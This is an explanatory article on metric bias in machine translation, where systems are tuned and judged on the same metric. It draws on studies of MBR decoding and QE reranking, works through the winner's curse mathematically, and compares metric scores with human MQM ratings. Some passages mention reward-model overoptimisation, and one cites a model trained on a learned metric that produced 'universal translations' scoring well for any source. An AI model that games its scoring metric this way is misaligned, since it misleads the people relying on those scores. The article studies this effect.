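# Metric bias when machine translation systems are tuned and judged on the same metric

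## What does it mean to tune and judge a translation system on the same metric?

Developers can evaluate a machine translation system by asking people to rate its output, which is slow and costs money, or by running an automatic metric, a program that scores translations. They now also use metrics inside the systems themselves, to pick the best of many candidate translations, to filter the sentences a model trains on, or to replace human preferences when a model learns which of two outputs to favour.

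A team tunes and judges a translation system on the same metric when, for example, it uses COMET, a popular metric, to choose the system's outputs and then reports the system's COMET score. The score will almost certainly rise, partly because of the choosing itself and perhaps partly because the translations are better. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) call the part of the rise that exceeds the real gain in quality *metric bias*. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the practice that causes it *metric interference*, or MINT, which means using the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation.

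### How automatic metrics work

The oldest metrics still in common use compare a translation with a reference, usually a human translation of the same text. BLEU measures what proportion of the translation's single words also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of those four proportions and lowers the score if the translation is too short. chrF makes a similar comparison with runs of characters. Both are lexical metrics, which match strings and don't take meaning into account.

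*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence reporting that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", roughly "as anyone could have foreseen". One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably", and another that it happened "on cue". The machine translation had it coming "with announcement", which is wrong. If the "predictably" version is the reference, the good "on cue" version and the machine translation each share exactly two words with it, "The outbreak", so a lexical metric gives them nearly the same score.

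Learned metrics are an attempt to fix this. They are neural networks trained to predict the score a human rater would give. The COMET network, which Rei, Stewart and colleagues introduced in *COMET* (2020), takes the source, the translation and the reference as input. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes how a multilingual language model first converts every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, a pooling step condenses these into one vector per text, and a small network turns the result into a quality score. BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. More recent learned metrics include MetricX, from Google, and XCOMET, a relative of COMET that also predicts which stretches of the translation contain errors.

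Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a human reference, so they can run on any sentence at any time, including while a system is translating. The best known is CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues built on the COMET framework in *CometKiwi* (2022) and Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues enlarged in *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023). According to *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), the network makes one vector for the source and one for the translation, concatenates them with their absolute difference and element-by-element product, and computes a score from the result. XCOMET and MetricX also come in QE versions.

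All of these networks learn from human scores, and the largest public collection comes from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers collect human ratings of the systems that take part. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes how metric developers train new metrics on the ratings from past years. BLEURT's first multilingual version trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2018, and its successor added 2019. An early COMET model used 2017 to 2019. *MetricX-24* (2024) used simple 0–100 ratings from 2015 to 2022 and more detailed error annotations from 2021 and 2022, and *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) extended both sets to 2023. Metrics from different developers have therefore learned largely from the same raters judging the same systems.

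A learned metric is a statistical model of human ratings, so its scores depend on the data it was trained on. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave COMET a file of empty lines in place of German translations. The empty lines scored 0.335 on average, compared with 0.837 for a commercial system. A human rater would have given them zero, but the training data probably contained no empty lines. The team also retrained COMET after deleting the lowest-scoring quarter of the English–German ratings, and its average score for the same set of English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

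### How human raters score: MQM and ESA

Researchers test a metric for bias by comparing its scores with human judgements, so it matters how people make those judgements. For years WMT relied mostly on direct assessment, in which a rater scores a translation from 0 to 100. In two newer procedures, the rater finds the errors first.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the more demanding of the two. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed the version that Kovacs and colleagues, among others, later followed. A professional translator compares a document with its source text one segment at a time, where a segment is a sentence or a short paragraph. The translator highlights every error in the segment, or the five worst if there are more, and gives each one a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy (such as mistranslations or omissions),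 fluency, terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats. An error is major if it could confuse or mislead a reader, minor if a reader would notice it but still get the meaning, and neutral if it is a matter of taste.

Each rater's score for a segment is then the sum of the points for its errors. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a neutral remark 0. If the segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, the rater marks all of it as a non-translation, which scores 25. Segment scores therefore range from 0 (perfect) to 25, and lower is better. Averaging over raters gives the segment-level score, and averaging over all segments gives the system-level score. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and one that separates the systems.

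Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the categories. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ask the rater to highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, with a special tag at the end of the text for anything the translation leaves out. The rater then moves a slider to score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The slider is labelled as no meaning preserved at 0, some at 33, most at 66, and perfect meaning and grammar at 100. The slider value is the score, so here higher is better. The highlighting helps the rater focus before scoring.

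The tutorial for ESA raters uses the German sentence "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" (the dog ran outside). The table shows the tutorial's markings and ESA scores alongside the MQM points that would result if an MQM rater picked the same severities.

| Translation | Marked error | MQM (0 is best) | ESA (100 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | none | 0 | 100 |
| The dog walked outside. | "walked", minor (accuracy: mistranslation) | 1 | 80 |
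| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside", major (accuracy: mistranslation) | 5 | 20 |

Another tutorial sentence, "The walked outside", leaves out the dog, and raters learn to give it 5 out of 100. MQM gives that omission 5 penalty points, the same as "stayed inside", so an ESA rater can distinguish between two serious errors that MQM penalizes equally. MQM penalties also add up with length. A paragraph with two major errors gets 10 penalty points, and repeating the paragraph would double that to 20, though the quality is the same.

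Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on the output of twelve systems and one human translation from English to German. ESA and a fresh round of MQM each put 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM campaign. ESA took about a third less working time per segment than MQM. The test covered only one language pair, so this is only decent evidence. Raters found 0.45 errors per segment in one ESA round, 1.00 in another with different raters, and 3.37 in WMT's MQM campaign. An absolute human score therefore means little outside the campaign that produced it, and comparisons are safest between systems that the same raters scored.

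Large language models can also rate translations in the style of ESA, using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) adapted this prompt to mark errors and compared it with XCOMET in reference-free mode.

### WMT and its official ranking

In the general translation task, WMT's yearly contest between translation systems, participants translate a common test set and the organisers rank the results. The official ranking is based on human evaluation, which has moved from separate marks for adequacy and fluency in 2006, through side-by-side ranking of outputs, to direct assessment from 2017. In 2024 professional translators used ESA, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which describes a dataset of nearly 50,000 outputs. The rating procedure can change the result. When Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals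 re-rate part of the 2020 contest using MQM, one human translation that WMT's raters had ranked last of ten came third. Automatic scores still matter, because the organisers order the systems by AutoRank, a combined automatic score, before the human results are in. WMT's separate metrics task compares metrics with human ratings, mainly MQM ratings since 2021.

### Choosing the output with a metric

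A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. The usual way to choose one is to look for the most probable, which doesn't involve any metric. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next word at each step, while beam search keeps a few partial translations at a time.

But a translation can be highly probable without being good. For the outbreak sentence, the model in Freitag, Grangier and colleagues' study gave the wrong "with announcement" a log-probability of −2.82 and the two human translations about −18 and −19, which makes the human translations millions of times less likely under the model. A developer can therefore draw a number of candidates from the model at random, in proportion to their probability, and use a metric to choose among them, rather than search for the most probable translation.

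*QE reranking* is the simple way to choose a translation with a metric. A QE metric scores every candidate against the source, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one.

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR decoding) makes it possible to choose with a reference-based metric such as COMET or BLEURT. The obvious obstacle is that nobody has a reference for a sentence the system is only now translating. MBR decoding gets around this by letting the candidates stand in as references for one another. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), described a version based on random samples, with 30 samples and the lexical metric METEOR. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues then brought in neural metrics, BLEURT among them, and drew 1,000 samples per sentence. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of candidates and $u(h, y)$ for the score that the metric gives candidate $h$ when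 $y$ is the reference, the output is

$$h^{\text{MBR}} = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\arg\max} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} u(h, y)$$

The method scores each candidate against every candidate in the set using the metric $u$, called the *utility metric*, and keeps the candidate with the highest average score. The method's name comes from decision theory, where maximising the expected utility of a choice is the same as minimising its expected loss, or risk.

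Take three candidates for the sentence about the dog. The numbers are invented, on a scale where 1 is best.

| Candidate | Reference A | Reference B | Reference C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The dog ran outside. | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | **0.90** |
| B: The dog ran out. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| C: The dog walked outside. | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

MBR decoding outputs A. It shares "ran" with B and "outside" with C, so it scores reasonably well whichever of them is used as the reference. MBR picks the candidate closest to the consensus, which works only if the consensus is sound. If most of the samples had used "walked", it might have picked a translation with "walked". QE reranking doesn't use the consensus. With the same model and candidates, it would output B if a QE metric scored A, B and C at 0.84, 0.86 and 0.71.

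The two methods also differ a lot in how much computation they need. With $N$ candidates, QE reranking runs the metric $N$ times and MBR decoding runs it $N^2$ times, which is 3 runs against 9 in the example. Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 candidates per sentence, which requires 128 runs for QE reranking and 16,384 for MBR decoding. With 1,000 candidates, MBR decoding requires a million. A common way to reduce the computation is to combine the two methods. If a QE metric first cuts 128 candidates down to 32, the MBR step needs only 1,024 runs, for a total of 1,152. Such a system has used two metrics to pick its output, and anyone who wants to judge it fairly has to know about both.

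Fernandes and colleagues compared these methods in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) and warned of "metric overfitting" when the evaluation uses the same metric used to pick the outputs, or a similar one.

### A formal definition of interference

Pombal and colleagues put the problem in two lines. Ordinarily a metric $\mathcal{M}$ takes a source text $x$, the output $h(x)$ of a translation model $h$, and a reference $r$, and returns an estimate of quality:

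$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$$

(A QE metric leaves out $r$, and a lexical metric leaves out $x$.) Under interference, some metric $\mathcal{M}'$ has already had a hand in the output:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r)$$

If $\mathcal{M}'$ and $\mathcal{M}$ are the same, the metric scores outputs that it was used to select. The formula describes this dependence but does not imply that the translation got worse. An output selected with COMET may well be the best candidate, but its COMET score is no longer independent evidence that it is. Only experiments can show how large the bias is.

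The influence can be direct or indirect. It is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs at test time, as in MBR decoding and QE reranking. It is indirect when the metric has shaped the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers a model learns in training:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \theta(\mathcal{M})), r)$$

A metric can indirectly influence a translation system when developers use it to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translated sentence pairs each, drawn from a pool of 10 million. One copy was trained on a random sample, and the others on the pairs that CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX scored highest. The selections barely overlapped, so a model trained on CometKiwi's selection learns from different examples than one trained on MetricX's, and it may pick up features that CometKiwi scores highly and human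 readers don't care about. A metric can also influence a system through preference tuning, in which the metric is used instead of a human judge to label one translation as better than another, and training pushes the model towards the one labelled better.

Metrics influence some systems both directly and indirectly. Fernandes and colleagues tested a reranker that computes a weighted sum of several QE metrics' scores and the model's own probability. They set the weights beforehand to maximise COMET on a separate set of sentences, so COMET affects the reranker's choices even though it isn't run at test time. By Pombal and colleagues' definition, the QE metrics influence this system directly and COMET influences it indirectly. The system's COMET score is suspect even though COMET's influence is indirect.

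An outside evaluator can easily remove direct influence by running the same model with greedy decoding, so the metric no longer chooses the output. Indirect influence is in the model's weights, so it remains regardless of the decoding method. An outsider may not know about it unless the developers say how they filtered the data and tuned the model.

The usual precaution is to evaluate with a *held-out metric*, one that had no part in tuning the system or choosing its outputs, so that $\mathcal{M}$ differs from $\mathcal{M}'$ in the formula. Pombal and colleagues still count this as interference if the two metrics agree for reasons unrelated to human judgement. Metrics trained on the same WMT ratings are obvious candidates.

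## Why does choosing outputs by a metric inflate its score?

Every metric scores some translations too high and others too low. Even if these errors cancel out across all the candidates for a sentence, the candidate that a system picks for its high score tends to be one that the metric scored too high. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 80, 84 and 76 out of 100, and the metric's errors are +5, −3 and −2, so its scores are 85, 81 and 74. The system outputs the first candidate, whose metric score is 5 points above the average of 80, even though its true score is only average.

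*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the general rule that an unbiased estimate stops being unbiased once somebody selects the option with the best estimate. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. It is also called "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

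### How much of the winner's score is error?

Write the metric's score for candidate $i$ as

$$s_i = q_i + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the candidate's real quality and $e_i$ is the metric's error, both measured from the average candidate. Assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. If the system keeps the best-scoring of $N$ candidates, the expected score of the winner is

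$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}] = \kappa_N \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\kappa_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact integral, which is about 1.87 for 20 draws.

The system sees only the sum of quality and error, so it can't favour one over the other. On average the winner's score divides between them in proportion to their variances:

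$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{win}}] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{win}}]$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same split for reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train chatbots. The right-hand quantity is the metric bias.

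The table shows two idealised cases, and none of the numbers come from a real metric. Both cases have 20 candidates and an error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Spread of quality ($\sigma_q$) | Winner's score | Real quality | Error | Score from a related metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

In the first row, quality and metric error vary equally, so half of the reported gain is real. The selected translation is better than the average candidate by 1.32, but its metric score is higher by twice that amount.

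A longer test set doesn't reduce this inflation. If a system chooses among 20 candidates for each of 1,000 sentences, the errors of the chosen outputs average about 1.32, and adding sentences only brings the average closer to 1.32. A gain can therefore be highly statistically significant even when half of it is error. In the usual winner's curse, by contrast, the error is sampling noise. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and selected the best of four rewrites by accuracy on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average rewrite was 1 to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Using more questions reduced the exaggeration. But a translation metric gives the same translation the same wrong score every time, so reducing the error requires a more accurate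 metric.

Hu and Tang separate out the error that all candidates share. This error can't affect which candidate wins. If COMET overrates every translation of a source sentence by the same amount, the same candidate still wins, and the greedy translation gets the same bonus, so the comparison between the two stays fair. The inflation depends on how well the metric distinguishes between translations of the same sentence. A metric can do this poorly even if it is good at identifying which sentences a system translated badly.

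### Related metrics and similar candidates

Now suppose an evaluator scores the winner with a second, held-out metric. If its errors have the same spread as the first metric's and a correlation of $\rho$ with them, its expected score for the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}[s'_{\text{win}}] = \mathbb{E}[q_{\text{win}}] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{win}}]$$

If the two metrics' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second metric shows a gain of 1.98 in the first row of the table, made up of 1.32 from quality and 0.66 from error shared with the first metric. This is closer to the real gain than the first metric's 2.64, but still 50% too high. The second metric would show the real gain of 1.32 only if its errors were unrelated to the first's. A held-out metric therefore has part of the same bias whenever it tends to overrate the same translations.

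In the second row of the table, the metric is the same but the candidates' quality varies only half as much, as it might if a strong model produced 20 translations that were all fairly good. The score still rises by 2.09, but only 0.42 of that gain is real. The bias grows from 1.32 to 1.67 because the metric's errors determine more of the choices when the candidates differ less in quality.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why choosing by a single metric brought no general improvement in their human ratings, although earlier studies had found an improvement. Translation models have got better, so there may be less left to gain, and the harm from metric bias may now outweigh that gain. They think the earlier gains came largely from fluency and style, and that modern language models already write fluently with greedy decoding. This is plausible, but they used only one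 translation model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, so they didn't test it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* offers a loose parallel. It compares two language models, one five times the size of the other, optimised against the same learned reward model, with a separate "gold" model standing in for the true preferences. The larger model gained less gold reward from the optimisation, but the learned reward model overstated the gold reward by almost the same amount for both.

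### When more candidates make the output worse

When errors are normally distributed, choosing from more candidates always improves the output on average. In the first case of the table, going from 20 candidates to 128 would raise the winner's score from 2.64 to about 3.7 and its real quality from 1.32 to about 1.8, so the bias would grow too.

That reassurance holds only if very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that maximizing a measure can harm the real goal if the gap between the two has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are more common.

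This could happen in translation. Suppose one candidate in a hundred contains a false statement that the metric misses, and the metric happens to score these candidates above all others. A candidate picked at random then has a 1% chance of containing a false statement. For the highest-scoring of 20 candidates, the chance is 18%, because that is how often at least one of the 20 contains a false statement. For the highest-scoring of 128, it is 72%. These numbers are invented too, and no real metric is likely to be this bad. But even a rare error that the metric misses can matter a lot when a system searches many candidates for the highest score.

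### Does a human reference protect MBR decoding?

QE reranking picks the candidate translation that a QE metric scores highest. If the same metric is then used to evaluate the system, no other choice among those candidates could have scored higher. As Kovacs and colleagues point out, QE reranking wins on its own metric by definition.

MBR decoding is somewhat less circular, because it picks the candidate with the best average score against the other candidates, while the evaluation scores that pick against a human reference. Another candidate may score better against the reference.

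The human reference offers less protection than one might hope. It helps to split the metric's error for a candidate $h$ and a reference $r$ into two parts:

$$e(h, r) = a(h) + b(h, r)$$

The part $a(h)$ is the same whichever reference the metric uses. It could be a bonus for smooth phrasing or a missing penalty for a wrong date. The part $b(h, r)$ depends on the particular reference, for instance on whether it happens to use the same words. MBR decoding averages over many references, which evens out much of $b$, so $a$ has more influence on which translation is chosen. $a$ also remains when the evaluator uses a human reference, which can correct for a mistake that most of the candidates share but not for the metric's own bias.

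The automatic scores that Kovacs and colleagues report fit this picture. Each score is an average over 14 language pairs.

| Metric used for both choosing and judging | Method | Greedy decoding | Chosen by the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | MBR decoding | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| BLEURT | MBR decoding | 77.3 | 82.3 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | MBR decoding | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| CometKiwi | QE reranking | 76.8 | 85.5 |
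| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | QE reranking | 1.16 | 0.35 |

For every reference-based metric tested, the system that scored best was the one that used that metric for MBR decoding, even though MBR decoding did not use the human references to choose outputs. The MetricX penalty fell by 58% with MBR decoding, while the penalty from its QE version fell by 70% with QE reranking. The larger fall with QE reranking would be expected because the same score is used to choose and judge the outputs, though the two versions of MetricX also differ in other ways.

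### Wrong numbers and names

Choosing the translations a metric scores highest also turns up the ones it scores too highly, so researchers can use MBR decoding to look for a metric's weaknesses. Amrhein and Sennrich did this in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) with two early COMET models, from 2020 and 2021. They translated news between English and German and drew 100 candidates per sentence.

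In one German sentence, a musician called Green left his band in 1970, but MBR decoding with COMET produced a translation in which he left in 1980. In another, President Tebboune of Algeria became "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the 100 candidates had the right number or name, but decoding with COMET still chose one that had it wrong.

To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand the numbers that a script had flagged as wrong. About 4.5% of the numbers were wrong when MBR decoding used a lexical metric to choose outputs, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 COMET model and 16.6% for the 2021 model, which was trained on MQM ratings. Ordinary beam search preserved numbers better than any version of MBR decoding.

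They then measured how much COMET penalised particular mistakes by changing one detail in a human translation and recording how far its average score against the 100 candidates fell. Replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.024 in translations into English and by 0.011 in translations into German. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180. For comparison, switching to a second human translation of the same sentence moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average. A harmless difference in wording could therefore change the score five or ten times as much as a wrong digit, and a candidate with the wrong year could be chosen because COMET scored its phrasing slightly higher.

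The randomly drawn candidates used as references are often poor, which may be the only reason COMET missed the wrong digits. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by using human references instead. The penalties for wrong numbers nearly doubled, but so did most of the others, and changing a noun still lowered the score about five times as much as changing a number. The poor references did explain much of the 2021 model's bad result, though. When that model was used to select the candidates closest to the human translations, the selected translations had far more correct numbers than before, while the 2020 model's selections hardly improved.

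COMET may penalize wrong numbers too little because its training data contained too few of them. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore added about 61,000 synthetic examples to the roughly 640,000 human-rated translations used to train the 2020 model. Each example was a real translation with a number or name altered and a fixed penalty subtracted from its human score. With the largest of the three penalties they tried, a wrong number lowered the COMET score by an average of 0.393, up from 0.037 and slightly more than a wrong noun did.

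This helped but didn't solve the problem. Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. MBR decoding with the retrained metric preserved more numbers than before, but fewer than MBR decoding with BLEU, and beam search preserved the most. Using a larger share of synthetic examples made the results worse. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the cause is the language model on which COMET is built. During pretraining, it may have learned to represent different numbers almost identically, and later training on translation ratings may not easily undo that.

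The retrained metric agreed with human ratings of the 2020 WMT systems about as well as the original had, even though the two differed tenfold in their response to wrong numbers. This is worrying because researchers usually judge a metric by its agreement with human ratings. Ordinary system outputs contain few wrong numbers, so testing a metric on them reveals little about what will happen when a system searches through random candidates for the highest score.

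The experiment covered one language pair, a fairly small translation model and COMET models that newer ones have since replaced, so its error rates may not apply to current metrics. Metrics may also have weaknesses that don't involve numbers. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with the WMT year written in front of each translation, then scored one set of translations with different years in front. Changing 2019 to 2021 raised the average score from 0.737 to 0.749, because raters had given higher scores in 2021. Zouhar and colleagues describe MBR decoding as a way to exploit a metric's bias automatically. They cite an extreme case in which a model trained to maximise a learned metric produced "universal translations", which scored well whatever the source sentence was.

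### A false translation with a better score

Kovacs and colleagues give a more recent example, from a Chinese customer review. The customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence reads roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." The table shows three translations of that sentence, which differ mainly in how they render "not yet". This is a single illustrative sentence, so it can't show how often this happens.

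| Rendering of "not yet" | How the system chose it | MQM (0 is best) | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not yet" | greedy decoding | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| "they don't have it in stock yet" | MBR decoding with MetricX or XCOMET | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| "it was not ready yet" | QE reranking with CometKiwi | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

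The seller said nothing about stock. The human rater gave the second translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, as much as two major errors, but only 1 for fluency, so a customer who didn't know Chinese would have no reason to doubt it. MetricX and XCOMET both scored it above the other two translations.

The MetricX scores of the false translation and the flawless one differ by only 0.005, and all three XCOMET scores lie within 0.002 of one another. With XCOMET scores this close, a very small scoring error was enough to decide between the translations. This is the problem of similar candidates from the idealised example, except that here the candidates differed greatly in accuracy and the scores didn't reflect it.

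Kovacs and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A metric like MetricX compares a translation only with the references, not the source, so MBR decoding can select a fluent but false translation if the same error appears in many of the candidates. This doesn't account for XCOMET, which does use the source, or for the scores in the table, which come from comparisons with a human reference and still rank the false translation first.

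CometKiwi and COMET both scored the false translation below the greedy one, so they did not share the error made by MetricX and XCOMET. But an evaluator who chose outputs with MetricX and checked them with XCOMET would have seen higher scores on both, even though the two metrics come from different developers.

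## Do human raters confirm the gains that metrics report?

Human raters sometimes confirm the gains. In studies from 2021 to 2023, professional translators mostly preferred outputs chosen by MBR decoding with BLEURT to those from beam search. In 2024, Kovacs and colleagues ran a wider comparison, using a large language model and newer metrics. Many automatic scores rose again, but the human ratings showed no general improvement and several clear losses.

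### How the 2024 comparison worked

Kovacs and colleagues generated all the translations with Gemini 1.0 Pro, giving it five example translations in the prompt. They used one metric at a time to choose among 128 candidates per segment, by MBR decoding or QE reranking, and compared the results with greedy decoding.

They first scored the outputs with 14 automatic metrics on 14 language pairs. Metrics favoured the outputs they had been used to choose, and they also tended to give high scores to outputs chosen with similar metrics. XCOMET, for example, gave the outputs chosen with CometKiwi an average of 86.6, compared with 82.3 for greedy decoding. Lexical metrics tended to give low scores to outputs chosen with learned metrics. chrF gave the outputs chosen with MetricX only 50.3, compared with 57.2 for greedy decoding.

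Human raters then used MQM to score six of the language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. The texts for the Chinese and German pairs came from WMT 2023, and raters saw each segment in the context of its document. The other texts came from FLORES-200, a public multilingual test set, and raters saw those segments in isolation.

Each pair had 400 source segments, and a single rater scored all the competing translations of a segment. A strict rater was therefore strict with every method, which makes the comparison fairer. But each translation got only one rating, which Kovacs and colleagues say was all they could afford, so the study can't show how far two raters would have agreed.

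The budget also limited which metrics Kovacs and colleagues could test. Raters scored translations selected with MetricX and MetricX-QE in all six language pairs, but scored those selected with XCOMET, CometKiwi and COMET only in the German and Chinese pairs. For the African and Indian languages, the team added AfriCOMET and IndicCOMET, variants of COMET built for those languages.

### Higher metric scores without better ratings

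The table compares the automatic scores with the human ratings for the two metrics tested in all six language pairs. The automatic scores are averages over the 14 language pairs, and the human ratings cover those six.

| Judge | Greedy decoding | MBR decoding with MetricX | QE reranking with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
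| XCOMET | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| COMET | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 | 75.6 |
| **Human raters, MQM (lower is better)** | **1.52** | **1.59** | **1.77** |

Raters found no significant difference between MBR decoding with MetricX and greedy decoding, whose scores were 0.07 points apart. They rated the outputs chosen by MetricX-QE significantly worse than the greedy ones, giving them a 16% higher penalty, even though MetricX-QE's own penalty was 70% lower.

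XCOMET and CometKiwi were not used to choose the MetricX-QE system's outputs, but both scored them above the greedy translations, while COMET and BLEURT scored them below. An evaluator who checked the system with one held-out metric could have reported a gain or a loss, depending on the metric.

The automatic and human averages cover different sets of languages, which may partly explain the conflict, but Kovacs and colleagues also found it within single language pairs. Raters scored translations chosen with MetricX significantly worse than greedy decoding for Chinese–English. The same was true of translations chosen with MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET in Malayalam, and with the QE version of AfriCOMET in Swahili. Those same outputs had scored significantly better than greedy decoding on other learned metrics, such as MetricX and XCOMET.

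The next table breaks down the human scores by language pair. An asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding (p < 0.01).

| Language pair | Greedy decoding | Human reference | MBR with MetricX | Reranking with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 2.42 | 3.15* | 3.05 |
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.52 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.94 | 1.70 | 2.60* |
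| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 1.50* | 0.70 | 1.09 |

With the other six metrics included, the human data contain 24 comparisons between a single metric's choices and greedy decoding. The metric's choices scored worse in 18 of them, six times significantly at the 5% level, and better in the remaining six, never significantly. Chance alone would produce about one false positive in 24 tests at that level, so it's unlikely to explain six significant losses and no significant gains.

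COMET did better than the other metrics tested on German and Chinese. The translations it chose scored 2.07 in German, compared with 2.22 for greedy decoding, but 2.65 in Chinese–English, compared with 2.56. Neither difference is significant.

### Where the quality was lost

The next table splits the MQM penalty into accuracy, fluency and everything else, which here means style, terminology and local conventions.

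| Penalty, all six pairs (lower is better) | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX | Reranking with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Style, terminology, conventions | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Translations selected using MetricX were less accurate than the greedy translations, but their better style and terminology nearly made up for it. Those selected using MetricX-QE lost more accuracy and improved less in other respects.

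The trade-off between fluency and accuracy was clearest in Chinese–English, where the outputs chosen with each of the five metrics tested were more fluent but less accurate than the greedy outputs. With MetricX, the fluency penalty fell from 0.42 to 0.28 while the accuracy penalty rose from 1.72 to 2.57. The invented claim about stock in the shipping example is an accuracy error.

In German, choosing by any of the five metrics also made the output less accurate. The fluency penalty fell with COMET and MetricX-QE, stayed the same with XCOMET, and rose slightly with MetricX and a lot with CometKiwi. Kovacs and colleagues write that choosing by a single metric generally improves fluency in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training data), but their Chinese results support this better than their German ones. Accuracy did not fall in every case, since choosing by MetricX-QE gave slightly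 more accurate translations than greedy decoding in Swahili and Hausa.

When Kovacs and colleagues split the German and Chinese results by type of text, they found no clear pattern to suggest that unfamiliar text caused the losses. The WMT 2023 test set includes speech transcripts and posts from the social network Mastodon, which are rare in the metrics' training data. On German news, which should have been familiar, MetricX's choices scored worse than greedy decoding (3.47 against 1.95, where lower is better). They scored slightly better than greedy decoding on German speech transcripts, Mastodon posts and user reviews.

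### Did greedy decoding really beat the human translations?

In Kovacs and colleagues' results, greedy decoding beat the human reference in five of six language pairs, although they state that it did so in all six. The exception is Chinese–English, where the reference was slightly better, scoring 2.42 against 2.56 (lower is better). Greedy decoding's overall lead, 1.52 against 1.80, is significant, but Hindi is the only language pair where its lead is significant individually.

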